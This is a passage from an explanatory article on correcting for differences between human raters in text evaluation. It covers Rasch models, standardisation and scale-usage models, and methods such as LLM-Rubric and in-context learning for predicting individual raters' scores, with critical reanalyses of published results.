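Standardising distorts scores when raters see different mixtures of good and bad texts. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) illustrates this with a sentence that scores 50 out of 100. If the rater's scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes a z-score of 0. With scores of 0, 25, 50 and 75, it becomes 0.39; with 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. The rater may have had the same opinion of the sentence every time but seen it alongside worse or better ones.

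WMT, an annual competition for machine translation systems, ranked its entries by z-scores. Raters used to score isolated sentences, and almost every batch of 100 included all the systems. In 2019 WMT began showing raters whole documents, which left less room in a batch, so many batches omitted some systems.

Knowles recalculated the rankings without the lowest-ranked system. If standardising corrected only for differences between raters, the remaining systems should have stayed in the same order. The order changed in 18 of 25 rankings under the newer design, compared with 4 of 21 under the older one. Removing the top system instead changed 17 of the 25 newer rankings and none of the older ones. Many of the changes only swapped systems that were not statistically distinguishable. But in 10 of the 25 newer rankings, removing the lowest system also changed which systems were distinguishable.

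Knowles suggests having every rater score a shared set of texts, then using each rater's average and spread on that set to standardise their other scores. Like the calibration questions about grey circles, this assumes that people's scoring habits carry over to the rest of their work. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* examines a shared set from WMT 2022 and finds that even small features of the interface can affect how people score, so the shared set and the other texts should at least be presented in the same way.

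Standardising also can't help if raters fail to recognise quality. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), a human translation scored below every machine translation after online workers' scores were standardised, whether the workers only read the translations or also heard them.

### Different thresholds for each rater

Neither correction takes account of the fact that raters can only choose whole numbers. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, deal with this by adapting the threshold picture. They model a person's underlying answer to a question as:

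underlying answer = average for the question + shift + spread × personal reaction

Each person has one shift and one spread, which apply to every question. Cut points shared by everyone then turn the person's underlying answer into a score. This is equivalent to giving each person their own thresholds for how favourable a reaction has to be to earn each score. The table shows the result for a question with an average of 2.5 and cut points at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

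| Rater | Shift | Spread | Thresholds for the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Lenient | 1 | 1 | −2, −1, 0 |
| Central | 0 | 0.5 | −2, 0, 2 |
| Extreme | 0 | 2 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

Two numbers per rater are easier to estimate than a full set of thresholds, but they can't represent every habit. For example, a rater who uses 1, 2 and 3 normally but almost never gives a 4 has one unusual threshold, and the model can only move or stretch all the thresholds together.

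Rossi and colleagues applied the model to a customer satisfaction survey. The correction considerably changed the correlations between answers, and the corrected ratings were more closely related to what customers bought. This is better evidence than most corrections have, because purchases don't depend on how customers use a rating scale.

The model can still count opinion as severity. A customer who is pleased with everything gets the same positive shift as a lenient customer with average opinions. The model also needs many answers per person. In *rscaleUsage*, the manual page for a software version of the model, McCulloch warns against using it for surveys with only a few questions. The software takes a table in which every person has answered the same questions, but raters of text often see different texts.

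### The many-facet Rasch model

Examination boards have the same problem, since different examiners mark different essays. A common solution is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989 as an extension of a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It estimates the quality of each text, the difficulty of each criterion and the severity of each rater together. Difficulty here means how hard it is to get a high score on a criterion. For two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, the model is:

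log(probability of k ÷ probability of k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − thresholdₖ

The left side is called the log-odds. If it is 0, the two scores are equally likely. If it is 1, the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one, and if it is −1, the reverse is true. These thresholds mark where two neighbouring scores are equally likely, unlike the cut points in the earlier picture.

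Suppose a text has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds on a scale of 1 to 4 are −1, 0 and 1. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, quality minus difficulty minus severity is 2. Subtracting the thresholds gives log-odds of 3, 2 and 1. A score of 2 is about 20 times as likely as a 1, a 3 is 7.4 times as likely as a 2, and a 4 is 2.7 times as likely as a 3. For a strict rater with a severity of +1, the log-odds are 1, 0 and −1. Each rater's four probabilities add up to 100%, so we can calculate them from the log-odds.

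| Severity | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 0.2% | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.4% | 3.67 |
| 0 | 2.1% | 15.2% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 3.22 |
| +1 (strict) | 13.4% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 2.50 |

The two raters' average scores for this text differ by 1.17 points. For an excellent text with a quality of 3, their averages would be 3.95 and 3.67, a difference of 0.28 points, because the lenient rater's average is already close to the top of the scale. Shifting one rater's scores by a fixed number of points therefore could not correct for the difference on both texts.

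People outside testing rarely think in log-odds, so researchers often convert a text's estimated quality back into the score it would get from a rater of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does this for essays by language learners and calls the result a "fair average". Here the fair average is 3.22, while the simple average of the lenient and strict raters' expected scores is 3.08.

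Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version in which each rater has their own thresholds, so it can represent centrality as well as severity. When a text's quality equals the criterion's difficulty plus the rater's severity, a rater with thresholds of −3, 0 and 3 gives it a 2 or 3 about 95% of the time, while a rater with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 does so about 73% of the time. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate centrality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish correctly treat a large standard deviation of a rater's thresholds as a sign of centrality, but elsewhere in the paper they get this backwards and associate closely spaced thresholds with raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

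Thresholds can also come out in the wrong order, which may mean that people don't use the answers as distinct steps. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a question about genocide from a survey on hate speech. The question originally had five possible answers, but the thresholds for human raters did not work properly, so the survey's creators merged the answers into two.

### A common zero and overlapping raters

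The Rasch formula depends on quality minus severity, so the scores alone cannot determine the absolute level of either one. If we add 5 to the quality of every text and to the severity of every rater, all the predictions stay the same. Researchers have to choose a zero point, for example by setting the average severity to 0. The difficulties and thresholds need similar conventions.

A model can separate a rater's strictness from the quality of the texts only if the ratings connect all the raters through shared texts. Suppose one group of raters scores one set of texts, another group scores a different set, and the first set gets lower scores. The first group may be stricter or its texts may be worse, and the model would fit equally well either way. Collecting more ratings within each group would not help.

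Riley and colleagues' translation data include both kinds of design. For English to German, they divided the documents into seven sets. Raters A, B and C scored one set, B, C and D the next, and so on in a circle, so the overlaps link all seven raters. For English to Chinese, three raters scored half the documents and three others scored the rest. Every translation had three ratings, but none was scored by raters from both groups. To compare the two groups' severity, we would have to make a further assumption, such as that both halves were equally well translated on average.

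Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend about three to five raters per text, with overlap between raters across the whole study. The Microsoft conversations would probably meet this condition, because each had three raters chosen at random from the same 24.

### The OpenAI summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings from an OpenAI experiment in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to write summaries that people preferred (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained the models on Reddit posts but also tested them on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

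The reanalysis covers 6,312 ratings of these news summaries by 15 trained raters. The summaries came from 19 systems, which here include human writers and a method that copies an article's first three sentences. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Only 371 summaries had scores from at least two raters. Agreement ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for accuracy, on a measure where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement and larger disagreements count more.

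Most raters gave many 7s and few low scores, but raters 4, 10 and 12 did not, and the model generally estimated them to be severe. Rater 10 also stayed near the middle of the scale for many systems. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest using these severity estimates to decide which raters need more training.

They ranked the systems by raw averages, by a simpler Rasch model with no rater terms, and by the many-facet Rasch model. The table shows the order of four of the systems under each method.

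| Position among the four | Raw average | Model without raters | Many-facet Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T5 | T5 | Large human-feedback model |
| 2 | Model trained on news summaries | Large human-feedback model | Small human-feedback model |
| 3 | Large human-feedback model | Model trained on news summaries | T5 |
| 4 | Small human-feedback model | Small human-feedback model | Model trained on news summaries |

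The small model's place in the middle column is an inference, because the paper's text gives only the order of the other three. In the final ranking, summaries from the two human-feedback models also ranked above those written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them, and that a developer who relies on raw averages could choose the wrong system.

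One reason to doubt this explanation is that, according to the paper, most raters who scored an article scored all 19 summaries of it. A strict rater would then lower every system's average about equally, so severity could hardly change the ranking. But the published numbers leave some doubt about this design, since 19 summaries for each of 639 articles would require at least 12,141 ratings, almost twice the number reported.

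The large human-feedback model also overtook the model trained on news summaries before the analysis included any rater terms, so that change must have another cause. One possible cause is the move from scores to log-odds. In the worked example, raising the quality from −1 to 1 raises a strict rater's average score from 1.33 to 2.50, but the same increase in quality, from 1 to 3, raises a lenient rater's average only from 3.67 to 3.95. Small score differences near the top of the scale therefore count for more in log-odds, which could help a system that gets many perfect scores.

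The most serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system's summaries, so each of the 19 fits has its own zero. If one system's zero is half a unit higher than another's, its estimated quality will be half a unit too low in comparison. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that estimates from separately fitted scales are not directly comparable. Before comparing a scale based on human ratings with one based on LLM ratings, they shifted one so that a chosen question had the same difficulty on both. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe no such step.

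Separate fits also leave little overlap between raters. A rater who scores several summaries of the same article links the systems that wrote them, but each fit contains only one system. Within a fit, the only direct links between raters are the roughly 20 summaries that two or more people scored, and these have to connect up to 15 raters. Each fit also has to estimate six thresholds per rater from only about 22 ratings each, and most of the scores are near the top of the scale.

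The same rater's estimated severity varied from system to system. Some of this variation is probably chance, but a rater may also dislike one system's style. A model fitted to each system separately counts that dislike as severity and removes its effect on the system's estimated quality.

A better test would fit one model to all the summaries, with a single severity for each rater, and then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call their study a proof of concept, tried a joint model with an extra term for the system but could not estimate it. Such a term may be redundant when the model already estimates each summary's quality. Until someone runs the joint analysis, the study is good evidence that these raters differed but weak evidence that the human-feedback models were better than T5.

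### What the corrections assume

The Rasch model places all texts on a single line of quality and assumes that all raters share it. Raters C and D violate this assumption because they have opposite tastes in length. The model would estimate from their scores that short and long texts are equally good and that both raters are equally severe, so the correction would change nothing.

Real raters can differ in a similar but milder way. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to label the same 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not. One person called 379 of them racist and another 1,575. If the raters differed only in severity, a single line with a different threshold for each person would be enough. The researchers used a model that can sort raters into groups, each with its own line,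 with the number of groups estimated from the data. They found two groups, whose lines correlated at 0.60. The groups largely agreed about which comments were worse, but they differed most over politically charged language. Correcting only for severity would hide this difference by placing both groups on the same line.

The standard model also assumes that a rater's severity stays constant throughout a study, although *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that it can drift and needs monitoring. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) discusses other assumptions, including that all raters are equally consistent and that the order in which they see the texts doesn't matter. Newer models relax some of these assumptions, but they have to estimate more parameters from the same ratings.

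Researchers can check some of this. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model to ratings of summaries and examines how far its predictions are from the actual scores, whether its estimates separate the summaries clearly enough given their uncertainty, and whether raters use every score. These checks can help reveal a poor model, but a good fit would not prove that severity caused a low score.

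The estimation can also fail. The Rasch model is part of item response theory, a family of models that psychologists developed for tests with many test-takers. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six AI benchmarks and compared four ways of estimating such models. The traditional methods could become impractical with very large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI systems or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. The simulations did not include human raters, but a study with 19 systems and 15 raters also has far less variety than a school examination with thousands of students.

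Wang and Shah assume almost nothing about how people use the scale. In their main analysis, all reviewers agree on which items are better and give better items higher scores, but each reviewer may otherwise turn quality into scores in any way. They ask whether scores from different reviewers still contain any useful information.

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reviewer gets a different paper, assigned at random. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.9 and the worse one scores 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, it scores 0.7 and the better one scores 0.3. Choosing the paper with the higher score is therefore right half the time, no better than chance.

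But the gap is 0.8 when the higher score is right and only 0.4 when it is wrong. Wang and Shah use this by choosing the higher-scoring paper with a probability that grows with the gap:

probability = ½ × (1 + gap ÷ (1 + gap))

In the example, this rule is right 72% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, or 54% overall, so using the scores is only four percentage points better than tossing a coin. Wang and Shah prove that the rule beats a coin toss whatever the reviewers' habits, and that no rule without randomness can guarantee this. Having one reviewer score both papers would be far more useful, since under these assumptions that reviewer always puts them in the right order.

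### Ratings or comparisons

Instead of scoring texts, raters can say which of two they prefer. Severity then has no effect, and centrality can have one only if raters are allowed to call a tie. Comparisons do not show whether either text is good enough, and they can take more work. For example, 19 summaries of one article need 19 scores from a rater but form 171 possible pairs, though a study would not have to use every pair.

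*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise judgments with scores, using 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. The researchers told a language model to write three answers per task, one excellent, one good and one intermediate. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored each one with a rubric, a list of criteria that add or deduct points. The study did not test Likert scales.

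| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Better answer wins, per judgement | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations exaggerate the difference between individual judgements, because the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements of a task before ranking just three levels. Even a slight tendency to prefer the better answer can then produce a perfect ranking. The rubrics fell short partly because they often failed to separate the answers. When the researchers compared two levels' points on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties.

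Length explains much of the advantage of comparisons. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers created new pairs in which the better answer was shorter. The lawyers preferred the better answer more often than the 50% expected by chance, and the researchers estimate that about 66% of that excess was associated with length. Without it, the better answer would win only about 56% of comparisons. Both figures assume that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. The lawyers may have had good reason to prefer longer answers, since thorough legal analysis often needs more words, but comparisons do not remove the influence of length.

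Comparisons also don't remove differences in taste. C would choose the short answer in every pair, and D would choose the long one. In the legal study, a lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers only 66.2% of the time, though the lawyers often saw different versions of the answers. In the earlier study of aesthetic judgements, switching from scores to comparisons brought raters only slightly closer to the group's ranking.

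Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The raters chose the same summary as a researcher in 77% of comparisons. Researchers agreed with each other in only 73%, even though they had set the standard for the raters.

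## Can a model predict what each rater would say?

A rater-specific model predicts what a particular person would say about a text they haven't rated, whereas correction only works on scores a rater has already given. A developer could use such a model to learn that Ann would probably give a new answer a 2 and Ben a 4, without asking either of them. Hashemi and colleagues built one, called LLM-Rubric, for their chatbot conversations.

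### Nine questions and a small network

LLM-Rubric first gives an LLM the conversation with each of the raters' nine questions, one at a time, and records the probability the LLM assigns to each possible answer. For the question about conciseness, these might be 10% for a 1, 20% for a 2, 40% for a 3 and 30% for a 4. Eight questions have four possible answers and one has three, so each conversation becomes a list of 35 probabilities, x.

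A small neural network converts x into a prediction for one rater. Each weight in the network is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for everyone, and a personal part, which belongs to that rater. For a rater a, the calculation has three steps:

- z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ) × [1, x])
- z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ) × [1, z₁])
- probabilities of a's answers to question i = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ) × [1, z₂])

W₁, W₂ and Vᵢ are tables of shared weights, and the versions marked with an a hold the rater's personal weights. The function σ lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. Softmax turns the final numbers into probabilities that add up to 100%. The 1 at the start of each list lets the network add an offset that doesn't depend on the text.

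Suppose the LLM assigns a high probability to the answer that every response could have been shorter. In a simplified network with one layer, the shared weight on that probability might be −0.5. If Ann's personal weight is −0.7 and Ben's is +0.6, their total weights are −1.2 and +0.1. Long responses lower the satisfaction predicted for Ann but hardly affect the prediction for Ben. Ann's personal offset could also make a predicted 4 less likely for her, whatever the text. The network can therefore represent differences in taste and weighting as well as in scale use, like a model with both random intercepts and random slopes.

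The researchers get a single score by averaging the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gives probabilities of 5%, 15%, 50% and 30% to Ann answering 1, 2, 3 and 4, her predicted score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.05.

Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability the network gives to the raters' actual answers. It starts with all nine questions, then continues with overall satisfaction alone. The first phase helps because each rater gave only 31 satisfaction scores, but about 280 answers across all nine questions. But even the smallest network the researchers tried has several hundred personal weights for each rater. To limit overfitting, they chose how long to train based on how well the network predicted ratings it had not seen.

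### What the personal weights added

The researchers tested the system on simulated conversations left out of training. They also collected 223 real conversations, in which 13 of the original 24 raters talked to a chatbot themselves and then rated the experience. To predict these ratings, they used a network trained only on the simulated conversations. The table shows the typical error in predicting satisfaction and the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

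| Method | Simulated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 0.82 / none | 0.82 / none |
| LLM's own answer to the satisfaction question | 0.856 / 0.182 | 0.901 / 0.143 |
| The same, adjusted for each rater | 0.801 / 0.198 | 0.784 / 0.211 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.396 / 0.401 | 0.422 / 0.350 |
| LLM-Rubric without personal weights | not reported | 0.601 / 0.198 |

Asking the LLM directly how satisfied the user would be gave a larger error than ignoring the conversation and guessing the average. Most of the improvement came from the other eight questions. On the real conversations, removing the personal weights increased the error more than skipping either phase of training (the error was 0.525 without the first and 0.493 without the second). The most useful question was whether the chatbot's claims had citations, and leaving it out raised the error to 0.573.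 Leaving out the question about redundancy made no significant difference.

### Do the figures fit together?

The errors and correlations in the table are hard to reconcile, because a correlation limits how small the error can be:

smallest possible error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − correlation²)

With a standard deviation of about 0.82 and a correlation of 0.401, the smallest possible error is 0.82 × √(1 − 0.161), or about 0.75. The reported error of 0.396 is little more than half that, and would require a correlation of at least 0.88. On the real conversations, the smallest possible error is about 0.77, but the reported error is 0.422.

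The LLM's satisfaction answer, adjusted for each rater, passes this check on the simulated conversations, with a limit of 0.80 and a reported error of 0.801. The systems that use the other eight questions all fail. For example, when the researchers left out the question about the presence of citations, the correlation on real conversations fell to 0.075. A correlation that low should give an error close to 0.82, but the paper reports 0.573.

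The researchers might have calculated a correlation for each rater and averaged the results. This average would exclude differences between the raters' average scores, which a system could learn and use to reduce its error. But for this to explain the results on the simulated conversations, those differences would have to make up about 70% of the variance in satisfaction. The adjusted single question also has personal weights, so it could have learned the same differences, but its error was still 0.80.

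The official conference record of the paper by Hashemi and colleagues lists no correction. The documentation for argolab's *LLMRubric*, a later software version of the method, gives no results that might explain the mismatch.

The size of the gain is therefore uncertain. Hashemi and colleagues conclude from the errors that LLM-Rubric explains about three quarters of the variance in satisfaction, but the correlations imply at most 16% on simulated conversations and 12% on real ones. Removing the personal weights did make predictions worse on both measures.

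The same doubt applies to the rough error floor of 0.49 for predictions that ignore the rater. That system's correlation of 0.362 implies an error of at least 0.76.

### When the rater's other answers are known

The researchers also gave the network the rater's real answers to the other eight questions and had it predict only overall satisfaction. They call this version an oracle because a working system wouldn't have those answers. It shows how well the network could predict satisfaction if the LLM answered the eight questions just as the rater would.

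| Oracle version, real conversations | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With personal weights | 0.289 | 0.717 |
| Without personal weights | 0.389 | 0.582 |
| Without them, but with a curve for each rater | 0.302 | 0.650 |

Removing personal weights increased the error by 0.10 here, compared with 0.18 in the ordinary system, so by this measure they mattered less. We would expect this, because Ann's dislike of long answers already shows in what she says about conciseness. But removing them lowered the correlation by about as much as before, 0.14 compared with 0.15, so this conclusion also depends on which figures are right.

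The curve in the last row converts predicted scores into a rater's own numbers without changing their order, so it can correct for how the rater uses the scale but not for what the rater values. It recovered half of the lost correlation and most of the lost accuracy. Scale use therefore explains much of the benefit of the personal weights, and the rest probably comes from raters weighing the criteria differently.

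The LLM in all these experiments was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023 that is now outdated. On the real conversations, its answers about redundancy, conciseness and the number of exchanges had correlations below 0.06 with the raters' answers. A current model would probably do better, and judging by the oracle, this would improve the predictions considerably. The personal weights would still be needed, because the LLM gives the same answer for every rater.

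Work on calibrating LLM judges often doesn't account for who the rater is. For example, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge's score and its written reasons to predict human scores in a given domain. A correction that treats all raters alike is still subject to the error floor.

### One output for each rater

LLM-Rubric makes every layer of its network partly specific to each rater. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) uses a simpler design, in which raters share the layers that process the text and each rater has a separate output layer. Every rater's labels help train the shared layers, but only a rater's own labels train that rater's output layer.

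Davani and colleagues found that this design matched or beat the models they compared it with on seven subjective tasks. It can also estimate disagreement by comparing the outputs for different raters on the same text. If half the outputs are "hateful" and half are "not hateful", people will probably disagree. They found that this estimate tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty.

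In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), however, a model of individual raters did no better than an ordinary model built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The paper partly attributes this to the competition's scoring, which rewarded predicting the overall level of disagreement rather than each rater's view.

Separate outputs also require a lot of computation when there are many raters, and a rater who has labelled only 20 texts provides little data for training one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters who tend to agree and models each group. On several subjective tasks, this was more accurate than both a majority vote and separate models for each rater, and it took less computation. Two raters with C's taste for short texts would share a model, while D would be in a different group. A group model can't capture differences between raters in the same group.

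A model can also represent each rater with an embedding, a short list of numbers. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* reports that Mokhberian and colleagues took this approach in 2024. The network takes the rater's list and the text as input, and training adjusts the numbers until they help to predict that person's answers. With a list of ten numbers, the model learns only ten values per rater, rather than the several hundred personal weights in LLM-Rubric.

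### A jury of predicted raters

Once a model can predict individual raters, a developer can choose whose opinions to consult. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer specify a jury by assigning seats to people with particular characteristics. For a decision about online abuse, half the seats might go to women and a quarter to people under 25.

The system fills the jury seats with raters from its training data who have those characteristics, then predicts each juror's answer to the new text. It repeats this many times with different jurors, averages the answers within each jury and reports the median of those averages. For example, if five juries averaged 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.3, the result would be 2.5.

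This makes explicit a choice that a single score hides. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which jurors the developer asked for and choose different ones. But the jurors' answers are still predictions, and, as the evidence on scale use showed, a juror's age or gender is a poor guide to how that person rates. Gordon and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using characteristics only to select jurors and then predicting each juror's answers individually.

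### Past scores in the prompt

We can show a modern LLM some of a person's earlier ratings and ask how that person would rate a new text. This is called in-context learning. The model picks up the pattern from the prompt without changing its weights, so we don't need to train separate weights for each rater.

The best comparison of these methods comes from the 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a recurring competition. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its four datasets. Two use long rating scales, on which people rated how sarcastic a reply was from 1 to 6 and how closely one question paraphrased another from −5 to 5. The other two concern irony and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could predict the distribution of answers, each rater's own answer, or both.

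Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, won both parts with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model. They first trained it on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary, then on the competition's data, with each prompt containing ratings from only one person. To predict a rating, they filled the prompt with as many of the rater's earlier answers as fit within their limit, on average between 16 and 35. The model then gave a probability for every possible answer to the new item. For the two long scales, they chose the median of this distribution because it minimises the expected distance from the real answer.

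They also tested what happened with only one earlier answer in the prompt. The table shows errors in predicting individual raters.

| Task | Raters | Same answer for everyone | Many earlier answers | One earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| Paraphrase, −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.216 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.305 |
| Inference, three labels | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.321 |

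For sarcasm and paraphrase, the error is the average distance between the predicted and real answers, as a share of the scale's length. An error of 0.156 on the sarcasm scale is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 points when the same answer is predicted for every rater. For the other two tasks, the error is the share of wrong labels.

The last two columns give the most informative comparison, because both versions read the text and differ only in how many earlier answers they see. For sarcasm, the version with one earlier answer achieved about two thirds of the total improvement over the constant guess, and the other answers provided the rest. Most of the improvement therefore came from the text or from very little information about the rater. Earlier answers had a larger effect on the paraphrase task, which makes sense because an 11-point scale leaves more room for personal habits.

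Irony was much harder to predict. Only the winning system predicted individuals significantly better than giving everyone the most common label, and it reduced the error only from 31.6% to 28.9%. The organisers suggest the large number of raters may be the reason. Other reasons may be that the prompts held only about 16 earlier answers on average, and that a yes or no reveals less about a person than a score from 1 to 6.

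Choosing which of a rater's earlier answers to show the model can help. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an in-context system that came second using ten examples per rater. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, its results were more consistent when the examples covered the rater's different answers than when the team chose them at random or by similarity to the new text. If Ann's ten examples were all 2s, the model would learn little about which texts she would rate 4.

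Demographic details barely improved the winning system's predictions. Removing them left the error for sarcasm at 0.156 and raised the error for irony from 0.289 to 0.295. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved a smaller model based on RoBERTa. An LLM given 29 of a person's ratings may gain little from that person's age or gender.

Two teams used special codes or embeddings to represent the raters. Both did worse than the constant guess on sarcasm, with errors of 0.291 and 0.331. Their systems differed from the winner's in many other ways, so we can't conclude that embeddings are a bad idea. But with about 29 training ratings per person, using these representations wasn't enough to produce good predictions.

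A small model based on BERT predicted individual raters' answers best on the paraphrase and inference tasks, with errors of 0.080 and 0.124. The same four people rated every item in these datasets and explained their answers in writing, and the three leading systems all used those explanations. These results may not hold for ordinary ratings, which come without explanations and often from many more people.

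### Does a larger model help?

Sorensen and Choi also tested Gemma 3 in several sizes without extra training. For sarcasm, the error fell from 0.201 with 4 billion parameters to 0.192 with 12 billion and 0.176 with 27 billion. The trained 12-billion version, at 0.156, was better than the largest untrained one. But on the two small datasets, training made no significant difference, and the untrained 27-billion version did about as well as the winning system.

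Other studies of untrained models give mixed results. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) found that LLMs predicted a user's ratings better when the prompt included the user's own reviews, which show what the user liked or disliked in a way that scores alone do not. Asking the model to first write an imaginary review in the user's voice often improved predictions further, especially with smaller models.

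*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four strong LLM judges on the harder problem of predicting which parts researchers had liked or disliked in research reports that a system tailored to them. The judges received information about each researcher, such as the papers the person had chosen, along with six examples, but did no better than always choosing the more common reaction.

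The test was deliberately difficult. For every output that a user disliked, the study included two that the user liked, one of them as similar in style as possible to the disliked one. Always answering "liked" was therefore right about two thirds of the time. The result shows that a capable model with some background on a person isn't enough to predict that person's satisfaction, but it doesn't show that LLMs can't predict it. The successes in the 2025 competition depended on having more of each rater's past answers to the same question, and mostly on training for the task.

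### Profiles and explanations

A list of past ratings takes up space in a prompt and is hard for a person to interpret. We could instead ask an LLM to summarise the ratings as a profile in words. Ann's might read "rarely gives a 4, dislikes long introductions, forgives missing citations". She could read and correct this profile, which she couldn't do with an embedding.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared profiles with other methods. They used the paraphrase and inference datasets from the competition, each with four raters, and asked models to predict both a rater's answer and the rater's explanation for it. The models were small versions of Qwen3 (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (about 3 billion). Some prompts contained 50 of the rater's past answers with explanations, some a profile based on those 50, and some both.

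All the prompting methods were limited and unstable. Training a separate add-on to the model for each rater worked better. The researchers then improved on this by teaching the model what distinguishes one rater from the others. For each item, they paired the target rater's response with another rater's and trained the model to prefer the first:

- r(response) = log(probability after this training ÷ probability before it)
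- loss = −log σ(β × [r(target rater's response) − r(other rater's response)])

Here σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the target rater's response becomes more probable relative to the other response. On the inference task, both responses had to have the same label, so the model had to learn how the target rater explains an answer, not just that the rater often says "neutral".

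Unlike Dawid and Skene's model, this method treats the other rater's response as a valid opinion that belongs to someone else. The training made the generated explanations easier to recognise as the target rater's, but that doesn't mean the predicted scores are accurate. A model could imitate Ann's writing style and still get her score wrong, for example by giving her firewall answer a 4.

The study also found that a rater's style is much easier to identify from many answers than from one. Given a single answer and its explanation from the inference task, a statistical classifier identified which of the four raters had written it 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 answers from the same rater, it was right 96% of the time. Much of a single explanation's content depends on the sentences being judged rather than on the rater, and averaging cancels this out.

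### Predicting the spread without naming raters

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether people will disagree about a text, not how each person will rate it. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* tries to predict this from the text alone, using three collections of comments that people rated for offensiveness, hate speech or toxicity. One kind of model predicts the variance of the ratings directly. Another predicts what share of raters will choose each answer and calculates the variance from those shares.

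If a model predicts that half the raters will give a 0 and half a 2, the mean is 1 and the variance is 1. If it predicts that everyone will give a 1, the mean is still 1 but the variance is 0. The two methods performed about equally well, with a rank correlation between predicted and observed variance of roughly 0.3 to 0.45, depending on the dataset and the method.

Part of the error comes from uncertainty in the observed variance. The offensiveness data had only about four ratings per comment, and most of the toxicity data had five. If half of all readers find a comment offensive and half don't, four raters chosen at random will all agree about one time in eight. When they do, even a perfect model of the population would appear wrong.

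The study's Opposition Index measures how far a text splits people into opposing camps:

index = 2 × (smaller of the low share and the high share) × (1 − middle share)

If three people give a comment the lowest score and three give it the highest, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. For comments with an index near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. The models had few such comments to learn from, and some of the splits may have been due to chance. According to the study, extreme opposition between raters may also depend on their beliefs and experiences, which a model can't infer from the text.

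A predicted spread of scores is enough to decide which texts need more raters. But like a count of answers, it doesn't show who will give which score, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular reader will be satisfied.

### Raters the model has never seen

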